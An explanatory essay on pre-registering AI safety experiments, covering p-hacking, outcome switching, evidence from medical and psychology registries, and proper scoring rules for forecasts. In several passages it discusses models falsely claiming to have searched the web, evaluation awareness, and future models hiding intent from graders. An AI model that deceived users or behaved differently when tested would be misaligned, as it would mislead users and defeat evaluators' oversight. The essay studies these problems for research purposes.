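# Pre-registering predictions and analyses for AI safety experiments

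## What pre-registration is and why it matters for AI safety evidence

Pre-registration means making a dated, fixed record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before anyone has seen the outcome data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, a research methods paper, lists its key features: researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan in a repository where others can find it, and later report every analysis they planned. Medical researchers register clinical trials, and many psychologists register experiments. People who test AI systems for harmful behaviour have begun to do the same, often for unreleased models.

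### A test of whether the next model deceives users less

Suppose a company is about to release a new version of the large language model behind its chatbot, and an outside researcher wants to know whether the new model deceives users less often than the old one. She decides to measure how often each model tells a user that it searched the web when it didn't. This experiment is hypothetical, but a study from OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), includes deceiving the user about tool use among the misbehaviours it tracks.

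Once the new model is out, she sends the same 1,000 prompts (written requests) to both models. She then gives every answer to a grader, another AI model told to mark the deceptive ones. The grader marks 60 of the old model's answers and 51 of the new model's.

A difference of nine fewer in a thousand could easily be due to chance, and her conclusion depends on choices she has not yet made. A third of her prompts are programming questions, on which the new model did worse, and she could move those to a separate study. The grader marked answers that merely hinted at a search, and she could switch to one that marks only outright falsehoods. The company offers the new model in a fast version and a slower one that reasons at length before answering, so she can choose between two sets of results. She could count any drop as an improvement or require a drop of a fifth. If the results still disappoint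 her, she could leave the study unpublished. Each of these choices is defensible, and a colleague who expected the new model to be worse could use the same options to reach the opposite conclusion.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible decisions in a study that someone can vary until a wanted result appears. They argued that this can happen without cheating, as long as the researcher is unsure which choice is best and wants a particular answer. AI experiments add more of these decisions. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists several, including the settings that control how random a model's answers are, the number of retries, and the treatment of refusals. Researchers report few of these decisions in the published paper, so a reader who learns how one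 model behaved cannot tell whether the researcher also tried two others.

P-hacking means trying several analyses or settings and reporting the one that gives the wanted result. The name comes from the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models actually deceived equally often. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5 percent. In the example, two options each for the prompts, the grader and the model version make eight versions of the study. If the eight were independent and the models did not differ, the chance that at least one came out significant would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. The versions share many of the same answers, so they are not independent and the real chance is lower, but it is still higher than the 5 percent that a reader of the one published version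 would assume.

Outcome switching means reporting a different main outcome from the registered one without saying so. For example, a researcher might register how often a model falsely claims to have run a search as her main measure. If that rate doesn't change but the model happens to invent fewer citations, she might publish a paper about invented citations instead.

If she fixes the prompts, grader, version and threshold beforehand, her comparison is a confirmatory analysis, one that tests a claim chosen in advance. If she then notices that the new model's deceptions cluster in long conversations, she has done an exploratory analysis, which looks for claims in data already seen. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* treats both as useful to science and identifies the problem as presenting exploratory findings as if researchers had predicted them. The cluster in long conversations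 may be her most interesting finding, but she needs fresh data to test it.

Some methodologists think that reformers have oversold pre-registration. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require it, and objects to the rule that any unregistered analysis must count as exploratory. This seems right as a matter of statistics. If a researcher chose everything beforehand but kept the plan to herself, her p-value is still valid. However, her readers would have only her word that she did so, and that may not convince them on a question as contested as whether AI models deceive people.

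A registration also needs resolution criteria, which are written rules that a third party can use to decide whether a prediction came true. "The new model will deceive users less" is too vague. A usable version would be "On these 1,000 prompts, with this grader and these instructions, the default version of the successor will be marked deceptive at least 20 percent less often than the old model." Even "successor" can be ambiguous, since companies release models in several sizes and rename their product lines. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, ask for criteria precise enough that an outsider reading the registration could decide whether any new release qualifies, and they warn that writing such criteria is harder than it looks.

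Her experiment is a safety evaluation, a test of what a model can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity) that bears on harm. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's example of a capability is giving useful instructions for building weapons, and the example of a propensity is gender bias in rating job applications. Deception about web searches is a propensity, and testing for it is complicated by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Chemists and physicians don't face this problem in quite the same form. If the researcher's prompts read like exam questions, the new model might be honest on them and less honest with ordinary users. Pre-registration can't prevent this, but she can state in advance how she will look for signs of awareness and how many would make her discard the result.

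### The dispute over transfer

Even if the new model passes the test comfortably, researchers who are relaxed about AI risk and those who are alarmed by it will still disagree about transfer, meaning whether safety evidence from current models holds for later, more capable ones, up to superhuman systems.

Optimists think that much of the evidence from current AI models applies to future ones. Developers build each generation with methods adapted from the last, so if models have become more honest as they became more capable, that is a reason to expect the next one to be honest. Since nobody can experiment on systems that do not exist yet, optimists argue that people who refuse to learn from current systems hold a fear of AI that no evidence could change.

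Pessimists reply that weak and strong models may behave well for different reasons. A model that cannot sustain a deception gains nothing by attempting one. A much stronger model might be able to sustain one, and might also notice when somebody is checking. If so, we would see roughly the same clean record in current models whether or not later ones turn out to be safe, so that record is only weak evidence about later models.

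Some people who run evaluations share part of the pessimists' caution. Chan questions how well results carry over even from the laboratory to ordinary use, because users put a model in far more situations than its testers thought of. Williams and colleagues caution that results from one series of OpenAI models are no evidence about a model with abruptly new tools or powers. They add that graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. These are reasons to doubt that good behaviour will carry over, but they are far from showing that it won't, and optimists can fairly say that similar doubts apply to every forecast about a new technology.

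Both pessimists and optimists can explain away a result that goes against their view. If the new model's score falls from 60 to 30, the pessimist can say that the model recognised the test, or that it is still too weak to have any use for deception. If the score rises to 90, the optimist can say that the prompts were odd, that the company shipped an unfinished version, or that the next round of training will fix the fault. Any of these explanations might be correct, so arguing after the result is known tends not to settle the question. But if a pessimist would have taken a rise as support for her view, she has to count a fall against it at least slightly, and the same holds for the optimist with the directions reversed. Pre-registration is attractive here because both can write down, before they know the score, how much each possible result would change their view and which explanations they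 will accept for a result they didn't expect.

The deception test covers only one step, from one model to the next. The two camps dispute how many such steps it would take to say anything about a superhuman system, and no single registration can settle that dispute.

### Why a release makes a good deadline

A registration is easy to fake when the model is already on the market. The researcher could run her 1,000 prompts in every variation, pick the one she likes, and register it the same evening as though she had run nothing. Vaccaro discusses an objection from the economist John Horton and his colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She answers that the low cost strengthens the case for registration, because it tempts people to run dozens of versions and report one. She proposes that researchers disclose how many prompts and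 models they tried in pilot work, and attest that data collection has not begun. Researchers who lied would then risk more damage to their reputations, but the process would still depend on trust.

Registering a study before anyone outside the company can use the model removes most of the need to trust the researcher. Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol based on this. The researcher perfects her procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models count, and then runs it once on the first eligible model released. They designed it for scientists who use language models as measuring instruments, for instance to classify texts, but the logic suits safety tests at least as well, because those tests study the model itself. They estimate a median wait of about ten days for general-purpose models from four large companies.

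Within days of a model's release, anyone with an account can also send it the registered prompts and compare its answers with the prediction. This makes it hard for a researcher to hide a result she dislikes, or for a critic to misreport it for long.

The deadline constrains outsiders much more than insiders, because a developer's staff and any testers with early access can use a model for weeks before the public does. The release date therefore proves little about a developer's forecast, which should be judged by whether the staff had seen the particular data that will decide the outcome. A forecast is outcome-blinded if its authors fixed it before seeing those data, even if the model was already out. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was outcome-blinded.

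Outsiders can see how a new model answers their prompts, but not how often it deceives its everyday users. As Williams and colleagues point out, the most informative records of ordinary use are private and held only by developers. The model's raw reasoning is also closed to the public. The question "does the next model deceive users less often?" could therefore be about a fixed set of prompts or about real users. Anyone can answer the first version on the day of release, but the public has to rely on the company to answer the second. A registration should specify which version it means.

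### From trial registries to AI evaluation

Pre-registration began in medicine. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and, according to Vaccaro, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists later adopted a similar practice that, as *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* notes, puts more weight on the planned analyses.

Psychology adopted pre-registration after a run of embarrassments, which *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2017) dates to 2010 to 2012. The leading journal in social psychology published nine experiments by Daryl Bem supporting the claim that future events can influence people in the present. Diederik Stapel, one of the most productive researchers in the same field, confessed to decades of inventing data. In 2011 Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn published a paper on researcher degrees of freedom, and they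 later called the exploitation of these freedoms p-hacking. The remedy they proposed in 2011 was mostly disclosure. Researchers would decide before collecting data when to stop, and would report every measure and condition. Public registration spread as it became easier. The Open Science Framework, a website where researchers can lodge time-stamped plans, appeared in 2012, and AsPredicted offers a similar service with a shorter form. Vaccaro considers the early evidence on these reforms' effects encouraging.

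Machine-learning researchers took up pre-registration around 2020, for reasons that had little to do with safety. In *The pre-registration experiment*, a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) complained that their field rewarded whoever beat the best existing score, and that failed ideas went unreported, so other groups wasted time on them again. They invited papers without results. Reviewers judged the argument and the experimental design, and authors ran the experiment only after acceptance. This process is similar to a Registered Report, an article that a journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues repeated the exercise at NeurIPS in December 2021 in *The pre-registration workshop*, and traced it to a small computer-vision trial in 2019.

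Researchers who build predictive models already guard against self-deception by setting aside part of their data as a test set and using it once, at the end, to measure how well the finished model predicts cases it was not trained on. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) explains why this safeguard can fail. A researcher may adjust the model after a disappointing test, or may choose the prediction target and scoring measure that make the model look good. The paper proposes registering twice, once before training the model and again before using the test set.

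Experiments on how a model behaves towards people don't even have a held-out test set. Vaccaro observes that researchers have nothing to hold back when the experiment is itself the evaluation, and that they usually write the prompts for the occasion. Chan proposed that developers predict the results of a new batch of safety evaluations before running them, so that a regulator could see how well they understand their own models. By the summer of 2026, researchers had brought the separate lines of work together. Vaccaro had drawn up a registration template for experiments on AI agents, Thomas and colleagues had registered a study for models that did not yet exist, and Williams and colleagues had registered hypotheses about how well OpenAI could forecast the misbehaviour of its own model.

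## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

If registration restrains p-hacking and outcome switching, researchers who register should report fewer positive results. A positive result is one that supports the hypothesis under test, usually with a p-value below 5 percent. Most attempts to measure the effect of registration rely on this prediction. But researchers who choose to register may be more careful than their colleagues, or may register the hypotheses they doubt most. Either would produce a gap even if registration had no effect. None of the main studies assigned researchers at random to register or not. The studies that come closest to showing cause and effect examine what happened when a law or a journal required everyone to register, since personal choice can't explain those changes.

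### Large heart-disease trials

The 1997 law behind ClinicalTrials.gov required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. They had to name the main measure of whether the treatment worked, called the primary outcome, and any secondary outcomes. Shortly after 2001, many major journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large randomised trials from before and after this change. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, and all were funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later.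 All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half of these trials could have reported a success, and the later record might have looked much like the earlier one. Investigators before 2000 did have that freedom, and they identified no primary outcome in about a quarter of the earlier papers.

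Several other explanations fit the data poorly. Trials did not switch to tougher comparisons, since 60 percent of the earlier ones and 64 percent of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to almost all the later trials, which should have pushed the results towards success. However, ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design cannot establish cause. Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33.

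Two details in Kaplan and Irvin's tables weaken the case a little more. First, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000. Their investigators registered before publishing, but many may already have been collecting data, so not all of these trials can be counted as strictly pre-registered. Second, five of the earlier trials significantly reduced deaths from any cause, an outcome that is hard to redefine, compared with at most one of the later trials. The numbers are small enough that this difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, something besides the reporting of outcomes must have changed too.

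Other before-and-after comparisons in medicine have had mixed results. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues describe two in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024). In an unpublished 2015 study, Fang and Humphreys compared p-values before and after medical journals introduced registration requirements, and found no sign that the requirements had changed how many results fell near the thresholds for significance. In a 2022 study, Oostrom found that registration requirements reduced sponsorship bias, the tendency of a drug trial to favour the company paying for it. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin observed, but these studies don't show how much.

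### Outcomes that changed between registry and journal

Registering an outcome doesn't constrain researchers if they can publish a different one. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how often this happens. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the outcomes in the paper with those specified before the trial began. They judged the papers against CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that listed all five journals as endorsers. CONSORT lets researchers change an outcome if they say so in the paper, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

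Even by this lenient standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The trial researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their primary outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones. They left out a primary outcome altogether in 13 trials, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial on average. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals letters about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published 16 of the 20 it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

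Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* defended their practice, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be wrong. CONSORT already allows for this, since authors need only declare what they changed. The editors also wrote that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and they had a point. For one trial, the team found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, two in separate registries and one in the protocol, the trial's full written plan. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said that they lacked space to report every registered outcome, yet they published many outcomes that had not been pre-specified.

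A discrepancy isn't proof of bias, and Goldacre and colleagues didn't try to judge motives. For evidence on bias, they cite a 2015 review of 27 similar studies. In the median study, 31 percent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the studies examined the direction of the changes and found that they favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured.

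The two bodies of evidence from medicine are compatible. The NHLBI funded a small number of large trials and helped run most of the later ones. Goldacre and colleagues examined trials from many sponsors, where journal editors were left to compare each paper with its plan and often didn't see that as their job. The team could find switched outcomes only because the trials were registered, but most went uncorrected even after the team found them.

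### Positive results in psychology

Psychologists have mostly registered by choice, which makes comparisons between registered and unregistered work in psychology harder to interpret. The largest difference is between ordinary articles and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018, and in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

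The 96 percent figure is suspicious whatever explains the gap. To reach it honestly, psychologists would have to guess right almost every time and run studies large enough to almost never miss a real effect. Psychology is known for small studies, so much of the excess must come from p-hacking, hypotheses that researchers wrote after seeing the results, or null results that were never published.

It is less clear how much of the gap registration explains. A Registered Report combines a fixed plan, expert review of that plan and a promise to publish whatever the result. Any of these could lower the share of positive results. Researchers also chose the format themselves, and those who doubt a well-known claim have more reason to use it than those who expect an easy success. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both plausibly explain part of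 the gap.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, excluded Registered Reports to try to isolate the effect of ordinary registration. They matched each of 193 studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration or a $1,000 prize for publishing a registered study with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. This time the two groups had almost identical shares of positive results. Two earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, and by Toth and colleagues, had combined Registered Reports with ordinary registrations, and their results fell in between.

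| Study | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Type of registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% | Registered Reports only |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% | Both types |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% | Both types |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% | Ordinary registration only |

The studies counted results too differently to show that ordinary registration has no effect and that only review and guaranteed publication matter. Scheel and colleagues counted one central hypothesis per article. Van den Akker and colleagues counted the registered hypotheses in registered studies, but in unregistered studies they counted nearly every result that the authors hadn't labelled as exploratory or as a check. Minor results fail more often than central ones, so this method probably understated the unregistered studies' rate of positive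 results. Schäfer and Schwarz also found little difference in effect sizes between the two types of registration. The average correlation was 0.18 in 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 in 73 other registered studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Registered studies did differ from unregistered ones in how they were planned. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55 percent of registered studies and 23 percent of unregistered ones based their sample size on a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The median sample was 216 participants in registered studies and 116 in unregistered ones. Registration templates often ask for a power analysis, so registering may have prompted some of this planning. Conscientious researchers may also be more inclined both to register and to recruit enough participants. Matching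 studies by topic does not separate these explanations.

The evidence so far gives little support to some psychologists' fear that a fixed plan would make for dull papers that journals didn't want. In the matched comparison, registered studies spent about as long in review as unregistered ones and received slightly more citations. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, a paper on neuroscience, describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. They judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous and no less novel or creative, and the ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

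Reviewing studies before their results exist is a practice that predates psychology's replication crisis. The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a version of it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s, as Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) recount in *Registered reports*. They compared registered with unregistered papers over 17 years of the journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that the practice reduced questionable research. Parapsychology is an interesting test case because most scientists believe its true effects are zero. However, here too the authors chose whether to register.

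### How closely psychologists followed their plans

One reason ordinary registration might achieve little is that researchers don't follow their plans, or write plans too loose to follow. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first 23 articles to carry a pre-registration badge in *Psychological Science*, from February 2015 to November 2017. Claesen and colleagues had to set aside 11 of the articles' 38 registered plans. For four, they couldn't establish which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked basic details, most often the statistical analysis.

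Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed their plan exactly and one deviated but disclosed every change. In the other 24, the authors made at least one change that they didn't fully disclose. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis, in 13 studies, and the rules for excluding participants, in 12. P-hackers exploit choices like these, since dropping a few participants with inconvenient data can make a result statistically significant.

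Most of the changes may well have been innocent. Authors told Claesen and colleagues that reviewers had asked for different analyses, or that some details had seemed too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same internet address. Some discrepancies were tiny. One team had planned to test 80 children but recruited an extra one by mistake, which they disclosed. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations alike and did not ask whether any of them altered a conclusion, so their count is better evidence about transparency than about bias.

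They also judged vague plans leniently. If a plan listed several variables that might enter a model and the paper reported a model with some of them, they recorded no deviation. This was reasonable, but it means a researcher can have no recorded deviations by committing to very little. A reader who sees only the badge cannot distinguish her from a colleague who specified every step and then disclosed changing one.

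Later and wider checks found similar problems. Claesen and colleagues cite a review of 20 gambling studies registered between 2017 and 2020, in which 65 percent had undisclosed deviations from their plans, though over that period the plans became more specific and were followed more closely. They also cite Ofosu and Posner's study of 93 plans in economics and political science. In more than a third of the resulting papers, the authors departed from their planned hypotheses. In 18 percent, they added unplanned tests, usually without saying so.

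### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In economics, researchers can study the act of registering a trial separately from the detail of what is registered, because the American Economic Association's registry asks for basic facts about a trial and makes a full analysis plan optional. Brodeur and colleagues did this with 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of the articles, the trial had been registered before its listed end date, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

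To detect p-hacking, they used a caliper test, which compares how many published results fall just above the threshold for significance with how many fall just below it. The threshold is a z-statistic of 1.96, which corresponds to a p-value of 5 percent. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the two counts should be about equal. If far more results fall just above the threshold, either researchers have nudged some of them over it or journals have rejected the ones that fell short. The test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

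Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among results near the significance threshold, those from registered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from unregistered trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But among near-threshold results from registered trials, those from trials with an analysis plan were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant than those from trials without one. Using another method, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that a significant result was 2.09 times as likely to be published as a null one in registered trials without a plan, and 1.38 times as likely in those with a plan.

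People have often used these figures to argue for detailed plans, but they support that argument less firmly than they seem to. Brodeur and colleagues had not registered this part of their analysis and describe it as exploratory. The difference disappeared when they used a threshold of 10 percent instead of 5. When they added unregistered trials back into the comparison, trials with plans did no better than the unregistered ones. Perhaps plans help, or perhaps economists who registered without a plan were an unusual group who wanted the appearance of rigour without the constraint. The data are not enough to tell which, because Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between journals and for authors' universities and editorial posts, but not for authors' honesty or care.

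### A retraction over what had been registered

Protzko and colleagues seemed to have supplied the most encouraging evidence. They tested whether 16 new findings would replicate when researchers combined pre-registration with other recommended practices, and reported a success rate of 86 percent. *Registered report*, a 2023 survey of psychologists' attitudes to pre-registration, cited the result as showing that such practices can drastically increase replication rates.

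The journal retracted the paper in 2024, and the dispute centered on what the authors said they had pre-registered. Even taken at face value, the study could not have shown how much registration contributed, because the researchers combined it with other practices. The retraction removes a result that advocates had relied on, but it doesn't mean that the 16 findings were false or that registration is useless. It also shows that even researchers who study registration can make claims about it that don't hold up, so readers should compare such claims with the dated record.

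### The objection from weak theory

In their 2020 article *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues raised a different objection, that registration does not repair weak theory even when researchers follow a detailed plan exactly.

Suppose a psychologist believes that stress narrows attention, and registers the prediction that stressed volunteers will overlook more objects at the edge of a screen. If they do, she counts it as support, but if they don't, she can say that the stress was too mild or the screen too small, because her theory never specified how much stress or how wide a view was needed. Her p-value is sound and her plan was public, but the experiment had little chance of refuting the theory. If the theory had been precise enough to imply one result and exclude the others, readers could have worked out the prediction themselves and would have had less need of a registry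 to confirm that she hadn't invented it afterwards.

*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* makes a similar argument. It welcomes registration as necessary but argues that psychologists pursue publishable results when they should pursue problems. It says that even if every finding in psychology replicated, the field would have more reliable facts but they would still be unconnected. The paper sees Registered Reports as a way to put psychologists' desire for success to better use.

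Defenders of registration can answer that it was meant to solve a different problem, by telling readers which results the researcher predicted and how many chances she gave herself to be right. Readers need this information even in a field with good theories, and they need it more when theories are loose, because a loose theory can fit almost any result after the fact. Writing a registration may also expose a weak theory early. Van den Akker and colleagues note that it requires careful thought about hypotheses and analysis. A researcher who can't say what her theory predicts will find that out before she has spent her budget.

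Some questions also need little theory. A registered trial can show whether a drug prevents heart attacks even if nobody understands how the drug works. The objection is strongest where an experiment matters mainly for what it implies about something else. The dispute over transfer in AI safety involves such experiments, and registered tests will do little to advance it unless optimists and pessimists have theories definite enough to predict different results. Szollosi and colleagues were right that registration can't supply such theories, which is a reason to develop them as well as register experiments.

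### What seems to make registration work

Compulsory registration avoids the self-selection that occurs when researchers volunteer to register, and the clearest fall in positive results came in a field where registration was compulsory. But researchers can comply with a mandate by registering too late to serve its purpose. Since January 2018 the American Economic Association's journals have required researchers to register field experiments. Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35 percent of the results from randomised trials in those journals came from articles whose authors had registered before the trial ended. Across all 15 journals they studied, the number of registered articles fell from 83 to 29 when they counted only trials registered before the trial began. A mandate therefore needs to set a deadline for registration.

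A registration rule also needs to say what researchers must write down, since a plan that mentions only "health outcomes" leaves most of the choices open. In the registered economics articles, about a third of the results concerned outcomes that the registration didn't describe. The evidence that detail itself reduces p-hacking is still mixed. When Brodeur and colleagues sorted registrations into vague and specific ones, the caliper test showed no clear benefit from being specific. They also caution that the advantage of voluntary analysis plans might disappear if plans became mandatory, because reluctant researchers could meet the requirement with plans that constrained nothing. The strongest reason to require detail is that nobody can check a study against a plan that doesn't say what the researcher would do.

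Reviewing a plan before the results exist is the obvious way to catch an empty one, because a reviewer can still ask for the missing analysis or a larger sample. Nobody had reviewed the plans behind the badges in *Psychological Science*, and Claesen and colleagues suspect that Registered Reports would do better. But they also cite Hardwicke and Ioannidis, who found that journals had not always made the accepted plans for Registered Reports available, so outsiders could not check whether researchers had followed them.

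Someone then has to compare the finished paper with the plan. The *New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that any interested reader could do this. Goldacre and colleagues found that it took between one and seven hours per trial, with two people extracting the outcomes and a senior academic repeating the work. Few readers will do that much work before deciding whether to believe an abstract. Peer reviewers are better placed to make the comparison because they see the paper before publication, when an editor can use their report to refuse publication until the authors correct the paper.

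## Stating the expected result: forecasts made before safety tests

A researcher can register every step of her analysis without saying what result she expects. Her plan would protect readers against p-hacking, but she would have to add a forecast to show whether she understood the model well enough to predict the result.

### What a usable forecast contains

In the chatbot example, the grader marked 60 of the old model's 1,000 answers as deceptive. A usable forecast for the new model specifies a quantity, such as how many of its 1,000 answers the grader will mark, and gives a probability or an interval for it, such as "I am 80 percent sure that the number will be between 35 and 55." It also sets a deadline for running the test, because otherwise a forecaster who is wrong can say that the right model hasn't arrived yet.

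It takes many forecasts to judge whether the researcher's intervals are the right width. Her 80 percent intervals should contain the result about four times in five. If they contain it every time, they are too wide, and if they contain it half the time, she is overconfident.

The forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. Somebody who knows nothing about the new model can guess that it will score 60 again, and that guess will often be close if the two releases are similar. If the researcher forecast 45 and the new model scores 52, her forecast was off by seven points and the baseline guess was off by eight. She predicted the right direction, but her knowledge of the model made her forecast only one point more accurate.

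### Grading a probability

A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by stating their true beliefs. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. In the form used here, lower is better for both.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

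Suppose an optimist and a pessimist forecast whether the new model's score will fall by at least a fifth, to 48 or below. The optimist puts the probability at 90 percent and the pessimist at 30 percent. The table also includes a third person, who has no idea and says 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Brier score if it falls by a fifth | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it falls by a fifth | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
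|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (90%) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Pessimist (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| No idea (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the original example, the new model scored 51, so the fall was too small. The pessimist wins under both rules, and the optimist does much worse than the person with no idea.

To see why the Brier score is proper, let q be the probability a forecaster believes and p the one she states. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A pessimist who believes 30 percent and says so expects a score of 0.21. If he says 10 percent to sound more alarming, his expected score worsens to 0.25.

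Some rules that look fair fail this test. If a judge penalized each forecaster by the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the same pessimist would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting his real estimate of 30 percent and 0.30 for saying zero, so he would do best by exaggerating.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for events that forecasters consider very unlikely, which include many of the harms that safety researchers worry about. Suppose one developer gave a 1 percent chance that its model would help with a dangerous task, another gave 0.01 percent for a similar model, and both models helped. Their Brier scores would be nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 9.2, and a developer who had said zero would get an infinitely bad score. That seems the right way to treat false certainty about a serious harm, though it also means that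 one bad miss can outweigh many good forecasts. Since the two rules can rank the same forecasters differently, researchers should specify in the registration which one they will use.

A single test is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance of a large fall is 30 percent, a pessimist who forecasts 30 percent will still score worse than an optimist who forecasts a higher chance three times in ten. Forecasters need to predict many results, or predict a rate that can be scored against the observed counts, as OpenAI did with a binomial score for GPT-5.4.

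### Testing whether developers can predict their own models

Chan calls his proposed test of developers' forecasts a "prediction evaluation". He sketches one for a hypothetical licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing high-risk models.

The developer submits its model and the results of its own initial evaluations. The regulator then writes a new set of tests, covering the same category of task with a wider variety of inputs. In the new tests, the model might have different tools, or face questions about chemical weapons that the first set left out. The regulator describes the tests to the developer's staff, who work in a monitored environment where they can't run the tests on the model. For each test, the staff predict whether the model will succeed, and a judge compares their predictions with what the model does. If the developer runs the tests itself, somebody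 has to make sure that it doesn't adjust the results to match its predictions.

The restrictions are there so that the staff can succeed only by knowing how the model's behaviour carries over from one situation to another. The regulator could tighten them by giving only a general description of the tests, describing some and hiding the rest, or supplying fewer of the initial results. It could also limit the staff's use of the model, their time and their computing power. Chan adds that the limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

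Defining a good score is harder. Chan treats accuracy near 50 percent on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but that holds only if the model passes about half the tests. If it fails 90 percent of them, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90 percent of the time. Chan also suggests a comparison that avoids this problem, in which independent forecasters answer the same questions knowing only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer who can't beat them probably doesn't understand its model well, whatever its raw accuracy. The regulator would also learn more by asking for probabilities, since a "yes" doesn't show whether the developer is 51 percent sure or certain.

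If the developer performs poorly, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring once the model is in use, or block the release until the developer improves.

Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer who doubts that its tests are broad enough could run more of them. If the model behaves safely in all of them, the developer may have good reason to trust it even if some results were surprising. Everyone may also predict the results about equally badly, which would be useful to learn once but would leave little reason to repeat the exercise for each developer. Chan suggests that companies find out by trying prediction evaluations internally, where little depends on the outcome and they can vary how much time and information forecasters get.

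A developer that underestimates a model's dangerous abilities may harm the public, whereas one that overestimates them mostly loses time and money. A regulator might therefore penalise underestimates more heavily, but Chan warns that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate.

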